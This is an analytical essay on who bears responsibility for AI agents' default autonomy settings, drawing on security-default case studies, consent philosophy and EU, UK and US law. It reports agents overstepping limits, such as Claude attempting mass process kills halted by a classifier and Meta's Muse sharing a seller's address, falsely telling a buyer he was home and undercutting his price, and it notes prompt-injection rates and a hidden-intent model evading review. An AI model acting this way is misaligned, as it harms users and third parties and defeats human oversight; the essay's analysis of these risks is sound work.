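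The catch rates matter just as much. OpenAI's reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, close to the 89% in the example. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found a much smaller difference between people and automated review. Its 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action themselves blocked about 60% of those seven, compared with about 54% in the group with automated review.

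With those two rates, the example gives 561 harmful commands under the prompts preset and 537 under the automated preset. People who keep the default would be slightly worse off under the automated preset, so the small overall gain would come entirely from the 100 people who no longer switch to no-review mode. A gap of six percentage points could easily be chance in a study of this size, and the study didn't test Claude Code's automated reviewer. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the coding figures to an agent that manages someone's inbox.

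The result also depends on how heavily people use the agent. If the 250 people in no-review mode under the prompts preset each met three dangerous commands a year, harmful commands would total 1,285 without that preset and 603 with it, a reduction of 53%. Of those 603, 450 would come from the 150 people who use no-review mode whatever default the maker sets.

### What the autonomy setting leaves undecided

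In the example, every dangerous command is equally harmful and only the setting varies. In practice, several other factors affect exposure, and some can matter more than the setting.

A sandbox limits the damage from actions that no one reviews. In OpenAI's illustration of how its staff use Codex, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions that would have left the sandbox. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Changing the reviewer doesn't affect what happens inside the sandbox, where the agent can still ruin the project's files. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there without the reviewer seeing it.

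The model's behaviour affects how often dangerous actions come up. In the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Anthropic's latest models when automated review was off. Turning on automated review in Codex cut the success rate only by a factor of about three. For this one kind of attack, the choice of product affected the success rate far more than the review setting did.

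Connected accounts and the stakes of the task determine how bad a mistake can be. On the severity scale that Anthropic used for flagged sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors, but the classifier blocked this. The same mistake by an agent on a student's laptop, without access to a computing cluster, would have closed a few programs.

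Some of the harm also falls on other people. If an agent leaks a company's customer records, the customers suffer much of the damage, though they never saw the setting. Counting only the user's own losses makes L too low.

Counting dangerous commands one at a time can also miss harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user might forbid an agent from sharing a client list but let it read files, write summaries and send a newsletter. The agent could then put the list in the newsletter without taking any step that looks dangerous on its own.

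### Microsoft's security defaults

Account security offers a rough check on the formula, because companies have changed default settings for millions of people and then reported how many accounts attackers broke into. The best documented case is multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone.

In 2017, only 0.7% of the monthly users of Microsoft's business accounts had multi-factor authentication (MFA), according to Microsoft. The company made it free for all customers in 2018, and over the next year the share rose to 1.8%. In 2019 it began turning on "security defaults", which include MFA, for every new tenant (an organisation's own set of accounts). More than 80% of new tenants left them on. When Microsoft later extended them to existing tenants, more than 94% kept them.

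These figures suggest that a large majority kept whichever default they were given, since few turned MFA on when it was off by default and few turned it off when it was on. The exact share is uncertain because the 1.8% is a share of users and the 80% is a share of tenants. In addition, administrators made the choice for all their colleagues.

The 94% comes from a group that was especially likely to accept the preset. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, explained that Microsoft was targeting tenants that had never changed their security settings. Administrators could opt out at once or postpone the change for up to 14 days. Microsoft also excludes tenants from automatic activation if they have premium licences, their own access policies or old software that can't handle modern sign-in.

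The preset seems to have greatly reduced harm, but Microsoft has described the comparison group in three ways. In 2022, Weinert wrote that tenants with security defaults had 80% less compromise than the overall tenant population. In 2023, Microsoft gave the same figure relative to tenants without security defaults. Microsoft's *3 priorities for adopting proactive identity and access security in 2025* gave it relative to "unprotected tenants".

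These comparisons use different baselines. For example, if half of all accounts had security defaults, a rate 80% below the overall average would be 89% below the rate for the other half. All the figures come from Microsoft's internal data, and tenants weren't randomly assigned in any of the comparisons, so they could understate or overstate the effect of security defaults. Weinert noted that organisations without security staff, which security defaults were meant to help, often have the most compromised accounts. Tenants that turned security defaults off may have done so to keep using old, less secure software.

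*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much MFA protects the accounts that have it. Between April and September 2022, attackers compromised 0.0079% of Microsoft business accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without, a 99.22% lower rate for accounts with MFA. Organisations that use MFA may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. A second sample partly addresses this problem. It included 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use, and MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks.

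An effect of 99% per account and a fall of 80% per tenant can both be right. If no account in the comparison group had MFA, an 80% fall would mean that about 81% of accounts in tenants with security defaults had it. Some comparison tenants probably did use MFA, so other combinations of MFA use in the two groups would also fit. The worked example has a similar gap, with a fall of 87% for each user who takes the default and 64% for all users.

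A preset should also reduce risk less among customers who are already well protected. Microsoft reported that compromise rates fell by only 20.5% among premium customers who had its automatically enabled policies. This fits the formula, but Microsoft compared different policies and different customers, and it gave no control group for the 20.5% fall.

### Google's two-step verification

In *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*, Mardini and Kim (2021) announced that Google would automatically enrol another 150 million users in two-step verification, its version of MFA, by the end of the year. According to The Record's *Google to auto-enroll 150 million accounts into its 2SV feature*, these users could have turned it on but hadn't. This excludes everyone who would have chosen the protection anyway, leaving only people who would keep the default and people who would turn it off.

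Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had reached this number and that compromised accounts had fallen by 50% "among those users". The wording suggests that Google compared the same accounts before and after enrolment. SC Magazine instead reported that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones.

Both interpretations leave room for other causes. A change over time could partly reflect fewer attacks, and a difference between accounts could partly reflect Google's choice to enroll only people who already had suitable backup methods. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted that Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts. Kim also gave no figure for how many users turned the feature off.

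Kim's result also covers more than 2 million YouTube creators whom Google required to use two-step verification. They are a small part of the total, but a requirement differs from a preset because users can't decline it. Microsoft imposed a requirement on its consumer accounts in 2013 and reported that hacking of those accounts fell by more than 80%.

### Blocked macros in Office

Criminals long used macros, small programs inside Office documents, to install malicious software. They usually had to persuade the recipient to enable the macro, so safety depended on the recipient refusing, much as it does with an agent's permission prompts. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that users who open such a file now see a notice that the macros are blocked and a button that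 leads to safety information.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that criminals' use of macros in e-mail attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft only started rolling out its default block on macros in April 2022 and temporarily reversed it in July. Much of the fall therefore came before the block could have stopped many attacks. Proofpoint attributes the fall to criminals changing their methods in response to Microsoft's announcements.

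Attackers largely switched to other file types. Over the same months, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Containers were useful because Office recognises a file from the internet by a hidden mark, which a document inside a container may lack. Wixey, writing for the security company Sophos, described a similar move from Office documents to archives and disk images.

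The block's effect lasted beyond attackers' first reaction. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reported that macros barely appeared in campaigns by early 2023. But Proofpoint counted attackers' campaigns, so the fall in one type doesn't show how many fewer people had their computers infected. The percentages also can't simply be subtracted from each other, because the two types of campaign started from different numbers.

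In terms of the formula, the macro block lowered the harm from one kind of attack while the number of other attacks rose. Changing an agent's preset to stop accidental deletions wouldn't cause more of them. But prompt injection could follow the macro pattern, with attackers switching to whatever actions the new preset allows.

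## Whether keeping a default makes the risk the user's own

When an agent causes harm under its default setting, the maker can reply that the user was free to change the setting and didn't. This reply assumes that the user accepted the risk by keeping the default. Some users do accept it, but they look the same in the records as users who have never heard of the setting, so the number of people who keep a default can't show how many accepted the risk.

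### What consent requires

To consent, a person must understand roughly what they are agreeing to and have a real alternative. They must also do something that signals agreement, or stay silent when silence signals it.

Liking the outcome of a default doesn't make its risk the user's own. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, separates consent as an attitude from consent as an act, and argues that only the act can create obligations. A programmer may be delighted with automated review without having agreed to it, while another who agrees under deadline pressure may dislike it and still be bound.

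Coding agents mostly offer a real alternative to the default. Someone who dislikes Claude Code's auto mode can return to Manual with a few key presses, although they will then spend time answering prompts. A consumer agent may offer less choice. A person who denies Muse access to their e-mail gets an agent that can't handle e-mail, though they can still do without Muse. It is harder to tell whether people who keep a default understand it, and whether leaving it unchanged means they accept it.

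### The case for tacit consent

Silence can be a form of consent. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward discusses an example from Simmons's earlier work. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, that attendance is mandatory, and that anyone who objects should speak up. Nobody objects, so the members have tacitly consented, and a member who misses the meeting can't complain that he never agreed.

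Simmons holds that the members' silence counts as agreement only if they know the chairman is asking for it, have a reasonable time to object, and can object easily and without too much harm to themselves.

A programmer could come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose they read the notice that Claude Code now starts in auto mode, look up what the classifier allows, learn how to switch to Manual, and stay in auto mode. If the classifier later lets through a mistake of a kind they had read about, they can't fairly say that Anthropic imposed the risk on them. The conditions still aren't fully met, because the notice told users about the change without asking whether they objected.

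Edward argues that even someone who wasn't listening can consent. In his version of the example, one board member is daydreaming during the announcement, so his silence isn't a deliberate answer. Edward sees no good reason to deny that this member has consented, because the member could have paid attention and is responsible for not doing so. A user who dismisses a clear notice without reading it is in a similar position.

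This comparison has limits. Edward himself allows that inattentive silence might bind people to some things but not to more serious ones, such as obedience to a government. By the same reasoning, a user who ignored a notice might have to put up with an unwanted edit to a file but not with the leak of a company's customer records. The chairman also named the one thing that silence would commit the members to, while an autonomy setting covers everything the agent will do for months, which a notice can describe only in general terms.

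In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often leave a decision to others on purpose, because they are busy, think someone else knows more or don't want the responsibility. He considered leaving it to others a choice in itself, which forcing people to decide would override. Many programmers probably treat an agent's permissions this way, assuming that the maker has tested the default on far more sessions than they will ever run.

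Sunstein's argument applies only to users who know there is a decision they can leave to someone else. Even then, it does not fully excuse the maker, because users who leave the setting to the maker accept some risk but also make the maker responsible for judging that risk well. Similarly, a patient who lets a surgeon choose the method accepts that the operation may fail, but the surgeon must still answer for her choice.

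### Why silence proves little

Simmons himself would reject most claims of consent by default, because he holds that tacit consent must be deliberate. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke wrote that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. Simmons objects that people don't normally do these things to agree to anything. Many people even vote with little thought and no intention of consenting. Similarly, someone who starts a coding agent usually wants to get a bug fixed, not to agree to the risks of its default settings.

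Simmons accepts that an act can imply consent without being consent. For example, a person who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions as if they had agreed to. A user who enjoys the speed of automated review may similarly have no right to object to every small mistake it makes. But Simmons bases such duties on considerations such as fairness, so what the maker told users about the risk partly determines what it is fair to expect of them.

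The legal philosopher Joseph Raz required less for consent than Simmons did. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, he required only that people believe that their act or omission will change what someone else is entitled or obliged to do, and that observers will understand it that way. A visitor who has read the rules at a park gate can believe both things while intending only to take a walk.

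A user who has never heard of autonomy settings fails Simmons's test, which requires an intention, and Raz's, which requires a belief. They might pass Edward's, which requires only that they be responsible for their silence, but only if the maker had put clear information in front of them.

Even people who know about a setting may keep it out of inertia. In the search engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many participants who kept Bing after the paid trial said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Their settings were the same as those of people who preferred Bing. Under European law, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies.

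### How to tell agreement from inertia

A maker could separate these groups by asking people on the default setting what their setting is and which one they would pick if they had to choose now.

| | Would pick the same setting | Would pick another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the current setting | Agrees with it | Has put off changing it |
| Doesn't know the current setting | Would probably have agreed if asked | Carries a risk they would have refused |

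The maker would have to ask about the current setting before showing the menu, and allow for lucky guesses. If the question has three possible answers and people who don't know pick one at random, the share who really know is

k = (c − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where c is the share who answer correctly. If 60% are right, only 40% know their setting. Even this may be too generous, since someone can know the name "auto mode" without knowing what the mode permits. A better question would describe an action, such as pushing code to the project's main branch, and ask whether the agent would do it without asking them.

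The case for consent is strongest for users who know their setting and would keep it. Users who know it but keep meaning to change it are harder to classify. They never agreed to the risk, but they could have changed the setting in seconds, so they bear more responsibility for the risk than someone who didn't know about the setting.

A maker that counts people who would have agreed if asked is relying on what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypothetical consent. The encyclopedia is sceptical of most appeals to it, but makes an exception for cases such as an unconscious injured person who would have agreed to treatment if able. This exception doesn't fit software users, because the maker can ask them.

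Anthropic's published figures on Claude Code cover prompts, sessions and allow rules, but not what users believed about their settings. The closest evidence comes from the savings scheme at Roshan. About a third of the employees with a preset of zero and no bonus chose to save once they had to decide, which is probably too many to treat their earlier inaction as agreement.

### What Matt Robb allowed

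A click should be better evidence of consent than leaving a default unchanged, but in September 2026 two Muse users disagreed with Meta about what they had permitted.

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his home address. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, Muse told him "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, and the buyer left at 9:38 without the keyboard.

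Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but at first denied having let Muse share it with buyers. David Singleton, a Meta executive who works on Muse, said the company was investigating and that in similar past cases Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission.

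The investigation partly supported Meta. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Muse had drafted a template for the listing that included the pickup address, and that Robb had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time". He thought Muse would still check with him before sending the address or accepting an offer. Instead, it sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

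Robb therefore gave a sign of consent, but what he consented to depends on what the prompt said. Edward points out that people who sign a contract without reading it still consent to the small print. If the prompt stated that Muse would send the address to every interested buyer, Robb agreed to that even if he missed it. If it asked only whether Muse could always reply to messages about the listing, he agreed to a general kind of action and could reasonably have expected Muse to ask again before giving a stranger his address. Engadget describes the two options but doesn't quote the rest of the prompt.

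Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. The same gap exists for the allow rules in coding agents, where a user who approves one command also exempts many others from approval. A programmer can at least read the saved rule, while a consumer has to guess how an agent will interpret "always".

According to Mint, Meta said that it had not breached any privacy control but would make the permission prompt clearer. Robb may have misunderstood what he was allowing even if Muse enforced the permission exactly as Meta designed it. Meta's decision to change the prompt suggests that it thought other people could make the same mistake.

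Even fully informed permission wouldn't have covered everything Muse did. Permission to reply to buyers doesn't extend to telling one of them that Robb was at home when he wasn't. For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Meta warns users that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", but such a general warning doesn't mean that users have accepted the risk of every failure, especially when the agent ignores an explicit instruction.

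### What Jason Aten denies having allowed

In the second case, the two sides don't even agree that the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, was messaging his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as remembering "explicitly choosing not to let it have access" to his messages. He investigated and found that message syncing was on and had reached row 187,462 of his message database.

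Meta replied that this can't happen without the user's permission. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that a user must turn on both the Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that lets an app read protected files. Singleton said that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around these protections. Aten said that Full Disk Access had been off.

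An outside developer found some support for Meta's technical claim. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app to read the message database. macOS blocked the attempt. When he tried to go through another app that had access, macOS asked him to confirm. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read messages without permission, but that it would be very hard to reconstruct what had happened on Aten's computer. His test is good evidence that someone has to grant access at some point, but it can't show whether Aten did so, or whether he understood what he was granting if he did.

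Muse told Aten that it had been syncing his notifications, but both he and Singleton rejected that explanation. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Matt Fredrikson, who founded an AI security company, acknowledged that consumer agents aren't immediately transparent about how they use data, but suggested that people ask the agent for a plain-language summary. The problem with this advice is that an agent may describe its own permissions incorrectly. A dated record of each permission, with the exact wording the user saw, would be much better evidence.

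Aten also argued that even if he had unknowingly clicked something, it would still be bad, because nobody should design a system that surprises people like this. His argument can't establish that Meta read his messages without permission, but it shifts attention from whether the user clicked to whether the design made a mistaken click likely, which Meta can test and users can't.

Apple announced new controls for macOS on 2 October, although Apple didn't name Muse. According to the Los Angeles Times, it was concerned that agents were gaining broad access without users' "full knowledge and understanding". The maker of an operating system can therefore also decide how much an agent may do by default.

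### Whether the designer can avoid choosing

A maker might defend its preset by saying that there has to be one. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the general argument in *Nudge* (2008). Someone who runs a cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and that order will affect what people eat even if she chooses it without thinking. An agent also has to do something when it first needs to run a command and the user hasn't changed the settings.

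Every product needs some preset, which is a good reply to the complaint that a maker shouldn't influence users at all. But it doesn't justify any particular preset. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and whoever arranges it can still put the fruit first instead of the cakes. Anthropic also had a choice, since for several weeks it started Claude Code in auto mode for some customers and in Manual mode for others.

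If a preset affects what people end up with, and someone at the company had to pick it, that person made a decision for everyone who keeps it. This counts against the idea that users decided for themselves. Thaler and Sunstein similarly concluded that designers should choose defaults that leave people better off, because designers can't avoid choosing.

If users had to make an active choice of mode, the maker would not need to preset one, but it would still decide which modes to offer, how to describe them and which to list first. It would also have to set finer details, such as what counts as a dangerous command, because few users could sensibly answer dozens of such questions before their first task. The maker therefore decides part of every autonomy setting, even when the user picks the mode.

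### Maker, administrator and user

The maker has the most control. It writes the prompts, decides what "always" means and can change the preset for everyone who hasn't saved their own. It can also reverse a bad default quickly. In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, that let people make AI images from photos on public Instagram accounts unless the owner had opted out. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), Meta removed the feature three days later.

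The maker also knows far more about how users behave. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives knew at launch that frequent requests can lead people to approve them by reflex. This was a reason to let Muse carry out some previously authorised tasks without asking again, but the same knowledge weakens any claim that a user who clicked "allow always" had thought it through. Axios adds that users can limit a permission to one task, transaction or period, so Meta had narrower options than permanent permission.

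Makers gain from autonomy as well. Reece (2026), in *Muse's mission*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company expects to profit over time by taking a small fee from transactions. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* reports that the merchant would pay this fee when Muse helps someone buy, sell or save money. Every extra question gives the user a chance to abandon the deal, so Meta would have a reason to ask fewer. There is no evidence that this incentive affected the prompt Robb saw, and publicity like his gives Meta a reason to ask more. Still, a company that earns money from a risk has a weaker case for leaving all the losses to its users.

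Users can change the setting, and they know the stakes better than Anthropic does. Anthropic can't know whether a folder holds a hobby project or the only copy of a company's accounts. Users can also choose different settings for different actions. In Claude's apps, for example, they can always allow the agent to read their calendar but still require approval before it sends an invitation. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, as saying that an agent's risk depends on which keys the user hands over.

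However, developers can recognize some stakes without asking the user. Almost everyone would want to be asked before a stranger gets their home address, and Meta could have built Muse on that assumption. The user's better knowledge of their own situation matters more for unusual dangers, such as a test folder that contains live passwords.

When Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators several weeks to review the move to auto mode, it put them in roughly the position of Simmons's board members. They had notice, time and a simple way to object, and securing the company's systems was their job. An administrator who read the announcement and did nothing has therefore consented more clearly than most individual users. But the administrator consents for the organisation, not for each employee. If the administrator has locked the setting, the fact that an employee keeps it isn't evidence of what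 they want.

OpenAI treated defaults as partly the developer's job before most of these products existed. Its *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) divided responsibility among the developer of the model, the deployer who builds it into a product and the user. It listed the agent's default behaviour among the practices that could reduce accidental harm, and suggested that an agent favour the least disruptive way of reaching its goal. The paper was more about how a model tends to behave than about permission menus, but its reasoning also applies to them, because whoever sets the starting behaviour can prevent mistakes that users wouldn't know to look for.

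A sensible division would make the maker answerable for the risk the preset creates in ordinary use, because it chose the preset and could foresee that most users wouldn't study it. Users would answer for risk they knowingly add, for example by giving the agent live passwords after reading that the maker advises against it. Administrators would answer for the settings they fix and the systems they connect. One party's share of responsibility doesn't have to shrink because another's grows. A maker that ships a careless default is just as careless if a user who knows about the default recklessly runs the agent on a hospital's records.

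The person who ends up paying may not be the one responsible. The lawyer Douglas Wood told CBS News that if an agent overspends, the card issuer will argue that the customer authorised it to buy things. A user could then lose money because of a risk they never accepted in any sense that Simmons, Raz or Edward had in mind.

The user also cannot accept a risk on behalf of other people. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a right to act where the consenter would normally be free to act. Robb could let Muse share his address, but he could not authorize it to mislead the buyer. Bot Mutiny reports that the buyer came with his wife and daughter, waited about 20 minutes and believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. Rivera pointed out that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what their friends and family wrote, even if those people never agreed to it.

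## What the law asks of whoever sets the default

EU, British and American law has no rule specifically for an AI agent's autonomy setting. General rules on data protection, cybersecurity and defective products apply to it, and some of them deal with defaults directly. Data protection law mostly binds whoever decides how to use personal data, which may be a business that installed the agent, while cybersecurity and product liability law mainly bind the agent's maker.

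### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. By default, a controller may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. The rule limits how much data it collects, how it uses them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without some action by the person concerned.

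This rule limits what an agent can access by default more than it governs how often the agent asks for approval. An agent that only schedules meetings doesn't normally need the user's health records, so a preset that gives it access to them would be hard to justify even if the agent asked before every action.

Regulators enforce the rule. In 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the app had made children's accounts public by default. TikTok challenged the decision in court.

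If Matt Robb had lived in the EU, he could have argued that sending his address to everyone who made an offer exposed it to an indefinite number of people. Meta would have replied that he took action himself when he chose "allow always", so the exact wording of the prompt would have mattered legally as well as morally.

"Each specific purpose" is difficult to apply to an agent that does whatever the user asks. Britain has kept almost the same rule. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. The risks it lists include overly broad purposes and connections to databases the task doesn't need. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report is explicitly not guidance, so it creates no new duties.

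The GDPR usually makes the company using an agent responsible for its default settings, even when another company chose them. If a shop runs a coding agent on its customer database, the shop is normally the controller and must restrict a default that gives the agent too much access. The GDPR only encourages software makers to design products that help their customers comply. The maker is a controller only for data it uses for its own purposes.

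### The pre-ticked box

In Planet49 (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that failing to untick a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A German company ran an online lottery whose sign-up page had a box already ticked to allow cookies, and people had to untick it to refuse. The court reasoned that consent requires active behaviour. Someone who left the box ticked might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box.

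Planet49 applies only where the law requires consent, so it doesn't make a permissive autonomy preset unlawful. Organisations can often use personal data on another legal basis, such as needing it to perform a contract with the user.

Under the cookie rule, a company generally needs consent to read any information stored on someone's device, not just cookies, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. An agent asked to correct a spreadsheet can therefore read the spreadsheet without separate consent. A preset that copied the user's whole message history in case it became useful would be much harder to defend.

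EU consumer law has a similar rule about extra charges. If an online shop adds insurance to an order through a pre-ticked box, the buyer can claim back the payment for the insurance. It is less clear what happens if the buyer's own shopping agent sees the box and leaves it ticked.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act, the GDPR and the cookie rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that Parliament and the member states had adopted only the AI Act changes and were still negotiating the others.

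### Children in the United Kingdom

Britain has a stricter standard for online services that children are likely to use, even if the services aren't aimed at them. The ICO's Children's Code requires these services to set privacy to "high" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, taking the child's best interests into account. The ICO and the courts must consider the code, although it isn't a statute.

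Under the code, when a child changes a setting, the service should also generally let the child choose whether the change is permanent or ends with the session. A consumer agent that teenagers use would therefore need a session-only option as well as an "allow always" button, and its default should keep data such as location private. But the code concerns personal data, so it wouldn't stop a homework agent from deleting an essay without asking.

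### A secure default configuration

The European Union (2024) regulates presets more directly in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most connected hardware and software. Makers must supply these products with "a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. The only exception is for tailor-made products, where the maker and a business customer can agree otherwise. A maker therefore can't sell an agent with an insecure preset and rely on a safer option in the menu.

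The Act itself sets one default. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out, and opting out must be easy.

The law doesn't define a secure configuration for an agent. The maker has to assess the risks of its own product, so with good evidence it could probably defend either a sandbox or automated review. Prompt injection clearly belongs in that assessment.

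The law is harder to apply when an agent makes an honest mistake. Makers must also protect stored data against changes "not authorised by the user". If an agent deletes a folder nobody asked it to touch, the user could argue that the maker failed in this duty. The maker could reply that the user authorised the deletion by starting the task and leaving the agent on its preset. The dispute would then depend, again, on whether keeping a default counts as authorisation.

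Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. The other duties apply to those older products only if the maker substantially modifies them after the 2027 date. The Act will cover a commercial coding agent installed on a laptop more clearly than one that people use only through a website.

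### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Article 14 doesn't require a permission prompt before each action. Automated review might be an acceptable preset if a person could follow the agent's work and interrupt it in time. The reviewing model couldn't be the only overseer, because Article 14 requires human oversight. An ask-first preset might not comply either if people approved its prompts by reflex.

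Most coding agents fall outside the article. An AI system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, not because it can, for example, delete a database. The National Law Review's list of high-risk fields includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

An employer that sets up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may move the agent into the high-risk category and legally become its provider. The employer would then have to meet a provider's duties, including those under Article 14, even though another company chose the agent's default autonomy setting.

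The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the fields above. For AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI components that only assist users or provide convenience.

Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A maker that replaced permission prompts with automated review after the relevant date might trigger the duties, because the change would affect who checks the system's actions. It is unclear from the amendment whether a new preset alone would count as a significant change.

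### Product liability in the EU

The laws above set duties for companies, while product liability decides who pays after an accident. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it wasn't negligent. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems that people use through the cloud, as a product.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial later modification can bring them under the new ones. It may therefore be hard to tell which rules apply to an agent its maker updates every week.

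A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use, but according to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as a machine operator losing concentration.

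Keeping an agent's default settings is probably the most foreseeable way to use it, and is not misuse. A court should therefore judge the agent's safety with those settings, not as a careful expert would configure it. Evidence that most people keep the defaults would help an injured person make this argument.

The same reasoning applies to an ask-first default. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that users approve prompts without much thought, so neither could easily call such approvals unforeseeable.

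The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. According to the European Parliament's summary, an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use can be enough. If proof would be excessively difficult, a court may accept that a defect was likely. This could help someone who cannot find out why a classifier allowed a command.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, while companies can't claim at all. A privacy violation or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself, so the directive would do little for a person whose agent leaked their address or overspent on their card.

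### Design defects in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. An influential summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the costs and benefits of the alternative without using a fixed formula, but the comparison is roughly

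B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

B is the burden of the alternative design for each user, L is the loss from an accident, and P₀ and P₁ are the chances of an accident under the actual and alternative designs.

Suppose an agent's preset destroys important data for one user in 500 each year, and recovery takes 20 working days, or 9,600 minutes. The expected loss is 19.2 minutes per user per year. A prompt before every permanent deletion might appear 100 times a year and take five seconds each time, a burden of 8.3 minutes. If users stopped every mistaken deletion, the prompt would be worth adding.

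If they stopped only 13.6%, the refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers, the prompt would save 2.6 minutes and fail the comparison. An injured user would therefore do better to propose an alternative that doesn't depend on attention, such as keeping deleted files recoverable for a month.

In Benavides v. Tesla (2025), a federal jury in Florida considered the limits built into a driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving with Tesla's Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored their attention better.

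The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a maker can owe money for a design that allows carelessness even when the user is mostly to blame.

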